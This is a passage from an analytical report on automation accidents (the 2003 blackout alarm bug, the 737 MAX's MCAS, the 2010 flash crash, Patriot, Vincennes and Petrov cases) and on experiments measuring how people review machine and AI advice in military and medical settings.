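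The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, went through about a million lines of code and had to slow the program down artificially to reproduce the failure. After about eight weeks, they found that two processes could write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

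GE's customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering this bug. By the $3/n$ rule, that record could only put the failure rate below about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities had the system, and 100 copies accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year. The average may also understate the risk when the grid is behaving unusually, which is when operators most need alarms, because an unusual combination of grid events triggered the bug.

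GE Energy (2004) denied that its software had caused the blackout and argued that the operators still had access to accurate information. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American grid reliability council (NERC), also attributes the blackout to people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Both are partly right, since FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall and had not prepared its operators for an emergency. But the operators would have struggled to find the information GE referred to, because they would have had to search many separate screens for a problem without knowing that the alarms had stopped.

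### The 737 MAX and the function missing from the manual

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. It acted during manual flight if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

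On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, but the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely and reported some of the faults, but not that they had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight.

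A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The captain's instruments showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's, and the control column was shaking again. The crew started the checklist for mismatched airspeed readings while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. They did not identify the problem. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after a similar false reading.

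The Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on a single sensor had made MCAS vulnerable, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The flight recorder shows the two sensors 21 degrees apart during the take-off run, so comparing them would have exposed the fault before the aircraft left the ground. With two sensors, a computer cannot always identify which one is wrong, but it can detect the disagreement and switch MCAS off.

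Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard against MCAS errors. Following official US guidance, it assumed that they would respond within three seconds, and it did not consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake repeatedly. That safeguard was unreliable. On the two Lion Air flights, both crews had the switch that would stop MCAS, but only one crew realized they needed to use it.

### The 2010 market crash and the selling program

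On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the US regulators for futures and for securities, attribute the fall partly to a program that a large mutual fund company used to sell futures contracts on a share index. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints an edited summary, the company started it at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a fixed share of the market's recent volume, without regard to price or time:

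$$\text{contracts to sell per minute} = 0.09 \times \text{contracts traded in the previous minute}$$

Selling 9% of the previous minute's volume is sensible when high volume means that there are many buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 40,000, the program will sell 3,600, even if no new buyers have arrived.

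High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts the program sold and soon wanted to get rid of them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The program had responded to the rising volume by selling faster. Buy orders in the market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Anyone who checked the program only against its volume target would have found nothing wrong.

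At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, although the program kept selling until about 2:51. The crash therefore required both the program's selling and a market in which other computers were trying to sell and hardly anyone was buying. A minimum price or a minimum selling time would probably have made the program much less dangerous. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using both human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

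CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that its markets had worked properly and that the company's orders were legitimate. It noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. Those percentages understate the program's importance, because much of the volume came from traders passing contracts among themselves. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold a little over 80,000 contracts, while investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales, which was roughly 40% of the total and more than the entire 30,000 shortfall in buying. This doesn't prove that the market would have stayed calm without the program, since prices were already falling and other investors might have behaved differently.

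### Five failure modes

Five kinds of failure recur in these accidents, and most of the accidents needed more than one.

| Failure mode | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the world | The controller or operator acts on a false or misleading measurement | The 737 MAX's faulty sensor; the Therac-25's low dose reading; trading volume taken as a sign of willing buyers |
| Silent failure | Something stops working and nobody gets a warning | FirstEnergy's alarms; the Therac-25's skipped turntable check |
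| Hidden mode | The system does something its operators do not know it can do | MCAS |
| Lost interlock | Designers remove an independent safeguard and rely on the controller | The Therac-25's missing hardware circuits |
| Runaway interaction | Separate responses make each other worse | The selling program and the fast traders; power lines that fail and overload their neighbours |

Tight coupling makes runaway interactions especially dangerous, and an interlock that protects one component can contribute to one that harms the whole system. The fourth line in Ohio disconnected because its protective relay reacted to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. That pushed still more power onto other lines. In 2010, many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far. When these systems paused at about the same time, buyers for some shares disappeared,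 and many trades went through at absurd prices, from a penny or less up to $100,000. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped all trading in that contract at once. Because interlocks can have these effects on the wider system, engineers need to test them together.

They also need to keep interlocks independent of the controller. Software controls many of the hardware backups still in use, as Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, her review of the field 30 years after the accidents.

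### How much applies to learned models

Among the inquiries' findings, those about safeguards apply best to AI control, because these safeguards work even if nobody understands the controller. They include a relay on a power line, a circuit that shuts off an excessive radiation beam, a check that compares two sensors, and a warning that an alarm program has stopped responding.

The accidents also show that readable code gives limited protection. AECL had the Therac-25's code and still assured hospitals that the machine could not have overdosed their patients. GE's engineers could read its alarm software but did not find the bug until they knew to look for one. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents result from requirements that omit some condition the system will encounter, rather than from coding errors. The selling program did what its designers intended, and so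 did MCAS when it responded to the sensor it was given. Designers of a learned model can make the same kind of mistake when they choose what to score it on.

Readable code helped far more after the accidents than before them. Once investigators knew that the Therac-25 skipped its turntable check on every 256th pass, they knew exactly when the check would fail, how to correct it, and that every machine running the same code had the fault. GE was able to send a patch for the alarm bug to every customer.

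Suppose a neural network had been checking the turntable instead, and had wrongly approved its position about once in 256 setups. Investigators could have replayed the accident with different inputs and listed the cases the network got wrong, but they might not have found a rule as exact as the counter's. AECL could have retrained the network on those cases, but engineers would then have had to test it all over again.

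A learned model could be easier to investigate in one respect. The Therac-25 bug in Tyler appeared only if the operator made her correction within about eight seconds, and the alarm bug had a window of milliseconds, so engineers had trouble reproducing either of them. A network whose parameters stay fixed will normally give the same output for the same input, so investigators with the right records could reproduce its mistake straight away. (The ordinary software around the network could still have timing bugs.)

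Without a log, investigators may be unable to tell whether a sensor gave a false reading, the software gave a wrong command or the machinery failed to carry out a correct one. Users of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, asked its manufacturer, AECL, for a printed log to help diagnose faults, and AECL answered that the machine did not have enough memory. Nobody ever traced three of the six overdoses to a specific error, even though AECL had all the code.

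### Why inquiries cannot give a failure rate

Eleven Therac-25s gave six overdoses, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of treatments, most of which went well. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its machine before the first accident. Investigators work backwards from an accident, so they don't need to count the days without one.

Inquiries do not cover every accident either. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused them. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and eventually recorded the cause as unknown. They recognised the burns as an overdose only after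 a second accident there a year later.

Hindsight can also make operators look less competent than they were. Anyone reading the Task Force's timeline knows which telephone calls mattered, but FirstEnergy's operators had to work that out during a busy afternoon.

Successful rescues are even less likely to lead to an inquiry. The crew that flew from Denpasar to Jakarta overcame the fault that killed 189 people the next morning. If mechanics had replaced the sensor overnight, few people outside the airline would have heard of that flight. Accident inquiries therefore cannot show how often people catch a machine's mistakes or how many accidents automation has prevented.

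## Accident inquiries in missile defence and early warning

In three well-documented military cases, people had minutes at most to judge from a computer's output whether they were under attack. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system believed a computer that classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and shot them down, killing three airmen. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, officers on the cruiser USS Vincennes thought an airliner was diving towards them, although their consoles showed it climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. As in the civilian accidents, the computers followed rules that people had written.

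### The Patriot and the missing reply

A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects on its radar by how they fly. According to The Cove, it analyses features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. Some of its rules identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and so threaten the battery itself. The crew see the computer's conclusion as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

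Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had seen the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the battery's encrypted friend-or-foe query had received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

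The computer already counted a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so the Tornado's failure to answer the query did not independently confirm the classification, although it seemed to. The British board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show.

The crew had little other information. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see where aircraft were flying across the wider area.

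The board also criticised the classification rules, which were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The US Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

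The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot in general. Its operating procedure was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, all with success or probable success, and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the error rate per flight was about 0.005%. But Patriots engaged only 11 targets, so about 18% of those targets were friendly. A crew that knew only the error rate per flight would have trusted the icon on the screen far too much.

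The Board recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped the Tornado only if the Patriot crew had also had more time or better information, since even a sceptical crew would have seen the same thing on the screen, an apparent missile that returned no friendly identification signal.

Agreement between crews can mislead them too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how, on 2 April 2003, one Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot.

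*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a possible cause. When Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. If two radars create the false track together, their agreement is almost no evidence that the missile is real.

The friend-or-foe system had already performed badly in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Identification failed again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s and hit one. Investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew on watch did not clearly understand which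 of their identification functions were working. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. The cause was still under investigation when US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced the losses.

### What the Vincennes's computers showed

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and flew towards the ship from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airlines and the Iranian air force. The crew shot the airliner down with two missiles seven minutes after take-off.

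The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the admiral who led it, does not support the common account that the crew overruled a correct machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives that account, stating that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not even tell how large an aircraft was. A crew member labelled this one "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14 fighter.

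Aegis had accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the type that airliners use. Neither the climb nor the code proved that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can send such codes too, and Iranian ones sometimes followed airline routes. But the report concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

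| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 10,000 feet | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, where the captain had planned to fire, but he waits |
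| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet | An operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet | The first missile launches |

The F-14 label came from a machine reading that someone misunderstood. The supervisor had aimed a friend-or-foe receiver at the airliner as it took off. The receiver did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground there. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer then had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor found no match because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was 27 minutes late.

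Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. The captain's large screens could not show altitude. His air-warfare officer could have read it from the console in front of him, but passed on the operator's report without looking. The Fogarty report suggests that stress led the operator to fit the data to the attack he expected, or that he read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others took it for altitude.

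Ding describes another theory. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using. It may then have given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descent. The Fogarty report's timeline gives this some support. At 06:52, one operator looked up 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away. But a different operator kept reporting the descent, and there is no record that he looked up the old number.

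### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites detected the heat of rocket exhaust against the cold background of space, and sunlight reflected from high clouds could produce a similar signal, according to bad.technology, a website about technical failures. An investigation later traced the alarm to such a reflection, according to the National Security Archive.

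The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs, according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, lists the reasons he gave for doubting it:

- An American first strike with only five missiles made no sense.
- The system was new, and he did not yet trust it.
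- The warning had passed its verification checks suspiciously quickly.
- Ground radars had detected nothing.

The lack of a radar signal was the strongest of these reasons, because clouds that trigger a false alarm in a heat sensor do not trigger one in a radar. But a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a signal was weak evidence at first and became stronger with every minute. The argument about five missiles depended on a guess about American strategy, and would have been wrong in a real but limited attack.

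Petrov also said he had a "funny feeling" in his gut. Kovite argues that this feeling probably influenced him more than his stated reasons, since experiments show that people often misreport why they chose something. That may be true, but another officer could have checked the radars regardless of what Petrov felt.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the decision to strike back belonged to the Soviet leaders. If Petrov had passed on the warning, they could still have noticed that the radars showed nothing, though with less time and less knowledge of the software. He kept the false alarm from reaching them, and nobody knows whether they would have acted on it. His superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him for errors in his logbook.

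### What separated good doubt from bad

| Case | What the computer showed | What people did | Was there a separate check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Followed it, wrongly | No, the computer had already counted the missing reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile | Followed it, wrongly | Only a second Patriot, which could make the same mistake |
| Airliner, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a code that airliners use | Acted against it, wrongly | The schedule, which a sailor misread |
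| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Five missiles | Doubted it, rightly | Ground radars, which showed nothing |

A rule to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in the other cases. Petrov had evidence from a source that did not share the satellites' weakness. The Vincennes's officers had many reports of an F-14, but these all came from a single misread signal.

Evidence also has to be more likely under one explanation than the other. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which looked hostile. But its pilots were busy with the climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" on a military channel. In numbers,

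$$\text{odds of attack after evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if attacking})}{P(\text{evidence if airliner})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft is equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner, and that an attacker would ignore the warnings 95% of the time and an airliner 80%. Silence then raises the odds of an attack only from 1 to about 1.2. Suppose also that at that distance 10% of attackers would be climbing and 90% descending, compared with 95% and 5% of airliners. The chance of an attack is then about 11% given the climb that Aegis recorded, but about 96% given the descent that the captain heard about.

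Crowe would have disputed those figures, because he doubted that the altitude report settled the decision. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. If he was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless. He considered how close it would come to his ship, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past flights. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular airline flight and said they told an officer, but the officer did not remember this. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and his ship was not in the gunfight.

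Petrov also had more time to decide, which probably helped. He had about ten minutes, while the captain of the Vincennes had under four and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of time from the effects of better evidence and Petrov's technical knowledge.

### Decisions made years earlier

Operators can check only what the designers let them see. Ding argues that military inquiries focus on the final minutes before an accident and overlook how companies developed the software. The Fogarty report names the captain of the Vincennes more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

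In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had used an earlier version of the system in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. During a battle, operators therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering a display of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

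Ding blames the "waterfall" development method, in which a contractor writes the requirements, designs the system, builds it and only then tests it with users. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the Aegis software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. Testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

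An earlier Patriot failure had a similar history. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a battery to fail to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Ding thinks this explains the accidents better than the well-known theories of Perrow and the reliability researchers. An accident is foreseeable if someone has already reported the fault, and a well-trained crew cannot compensate for information they do not have. He accepts, however, that the false tracks from neighbouring Patriot radars would have been hard to predict.

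His evidence is stronger for particular faults than for the theory as a whole. American military software was typically built with the waterfall method, so the method alone cannot explain why some systems had accidents and others did not. His main example of a better method is an Air Force planning tool that engineers developed with constant user feedback. When it struggled with the number of flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, they fixed it within 12 hours. But that was one operation, and a planning error there would have done far less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

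Frequent changes also make a system's past test results less relevant, and Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command and control. Designers can avoid much of this conflict by showing operators mock-ups of the screens before building the system.

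## Experiments on people who review machine advice

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can measure how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, because researchers choose which advice is wrong. Researchers can also have a human give the same advice to another group, to test whether people treat a machine differently from a colleague.

### Cadets, civilians and a few seconds to decide

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In each round, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and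 taken the same test in an earlier nine-country survey.

Each person completed ten rounds. One of the identifying features was completely hidden in the last five, so the researchers counted errors only in the first five, where people could check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
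| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds in the first row, but people could follow wrong advice in only about half of those rounds, because the advice was right in the rest. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8%, and dividing the public's 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0%. These are close to the adjusted rates in the last row, which come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice that accounts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI.

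If the rates for rejecting correct advice are doubled in the same way, both groups seem to have rejected about 90% of it, which is hard to believe. The likely explanation is how the researchers counted. They write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds. Four of the nine equally likely versions of a round had AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it, and the table has 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the rounds with advice.

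A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the 44.4% is very weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

The same problem would make the rates for wrong advice too low, because people whose first answer was wrong had nothing to change when the AI agreed with them. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon a correct answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35%.

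Either way, the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but they say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, when people had less experience of AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

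Both groups responded similarly to the AI and the human analyst. The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public changed 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. People who followed the AI's mistakes might have followed a human's almost as readily, in which case the problem would be with advice in general.

The 702 young people were part of a survey of about 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) analysed in full in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. But half the advice was right, so changing an answer was often correct, and these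 rates mainly show how willing each group was to take advice.

Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. People who are bad at a task have good reason to take advice, but they are also less able to recognise bad advice.

### Strikes proposed by software and by officers

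*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found aversion to machine advice rather than automation bias. The experiments come closer to a real targeting job because Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the replica or human officers.

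Participants approved strikes more readily on a human officer's advice than on a machine's, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when they were given more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each strike. The same reader reports that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

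Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison with human officers also cannot rule out automation bias. It shows that the participants trusted the software less than they trusted people, but they may still have trusted it too much. For example, reviewers who approved 80% of mistaken strikes proposed by an officer and 70% of those proposed by software would be more sceptical of the software but would still approve most of its mistakes.

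People may be especially reluctant to take a machine's advice on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which a robot or a human advised participants on ethical decisions in a military setting. Participants often questioned whether the robot could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed it blindly, but this is weak evidence about what they did, since few people would describe their own decision that way. Still, the study fits the finding that Israeli personnel were most wary when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Judging whether an aircraft is friendly doesn't raise the same moral question.

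### Labels that made no difference

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets were asked to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person approached and produced a weapon or a harmless object, and could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips had no text labels. The others had labels like those an AI would generate, and half of these labels were wrong.

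In one series of clips, the person held either a rifle or a camera. With clear video, the cadets made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred video, they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2%, compared with 69.4% for correct labels and 66.7% for none. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Because the cadets ignored the labels, they also missed correct advice that could have stopped them shooting someone holding a camera. The camera had an unusual shape. According to the researchers' statistical model, when a person in uniform held it in a clear clip with a wrong label, cadets shot that person 68% of the time. The model's coefficients imply that a correct label would have lowered this only to about 65%.

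The study was also too small to rule out important effects, since only 27 cadets saw the blurred clips. For one type of blurred clip, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

Half of the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues regard this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile, but distrust was reasonable given how often the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

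### How good the machine is

Both the West Point and the Australian experiments used a machine that was wrong half the time. How much that matters can be calculated. Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $q$, the machine answers it correctly with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

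$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + (1-a)q}$$

Suppose a cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right half the time. If there are only two options and their errors are independent, the machine has a 23% chance of being right, so the cadet should usually ignore it. If the machine were right 95% of the time, that chance would be 85%, and the cadet should usually defer to it. Always approving the machine's advice can therefore be sensible for a reviewer who has an accurate machine and no separate evidence, but it makes the review useless because every one of the machine's mistakes is approved.

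Experiments suggest that people check less when a machine is consistently good. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites earlier work in which people who had seen a system make errors during their training checked it more carefully afterwards.

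The benefit of an aid also depends on whether people can see the answer for themselves. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a reliable aid improved accuracy on difficult tasks but made no difference on easy ones. An unreliable aid did not improve accuracy on either.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a military simulation in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a task designed to leave them uncertain. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each identification. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it did so at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, although in a second experiment people trusted the most human-like version slightly more than the least human-like.

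The robot's advice was as worthless as the advice in the West Point experiment, so accuracy cannot explain why people responded so differently. How hard the advice was to check probably explains more of the difference. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide in the easy rounds, and most of the Australians could see the weapon clearly. Participants in Holbrook's experiments could check the robot's advice only against their own uncertain impression.

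Medical studies show similar errors outside the military. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. A quarter is a high rate for trained people who had the original trace available.

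### What explanations do to reviewers

*Black Box Warfare* found that explanatory features made people less averse to the AI and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Whether this improves their decisions depends on which recommendations they then accept. For example, reviewers given a mix of sound and mistaken recommendations would decide better with explanations only if the explanations helped them tell which were sound.

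| | Accept sound recommendations | Accept mistaken recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 30% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% |

Explanations A and B both make reviewers more willing to accept the AI's advice. A makes all the advice, good or bad, look more convincing, while B helps reviewers tell good advice from bad. An experiment that measured only the increase in trust could not distinguish between the two.

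*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that, in a task with uncrewed vehicles, people used automation more accurately when its workings were more transparent. Showing them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy or speed or reduce their workload. This information may help busier operators, since some earlier experiments found a benefit when people had a second task at the same time.

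Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that this is more likely when an explanation is simplistic or mentally demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the output independently work better. This may be why source data helped the Israeli personnel, if they used it to judge the target and not just to feel surer of the software.

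Getting people to check machine advice is difficult. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, concludes that the methods tested so far have had little success, including those that focus on checking.

### Why reports from war look different

Experiments that find aversion to machine advice are hard to reconcile with some accounts of real targeting. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that an Israeli officer who used a system named Lavender described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding only "a stamp of approval". Israel disputes how the original investigation characterised its procedures. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. If the officer's account is accurate, several things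 could explain why experiments have not reproduced it.

One difference is volume. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would review 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, while each West Point cadet judged ten aircraft. The cadets also had only seconds for each aircraft, but they could see it and identify it from three features, whereas nobody can check a person's identity, movements and neighbours from scratch in 20 seconds.

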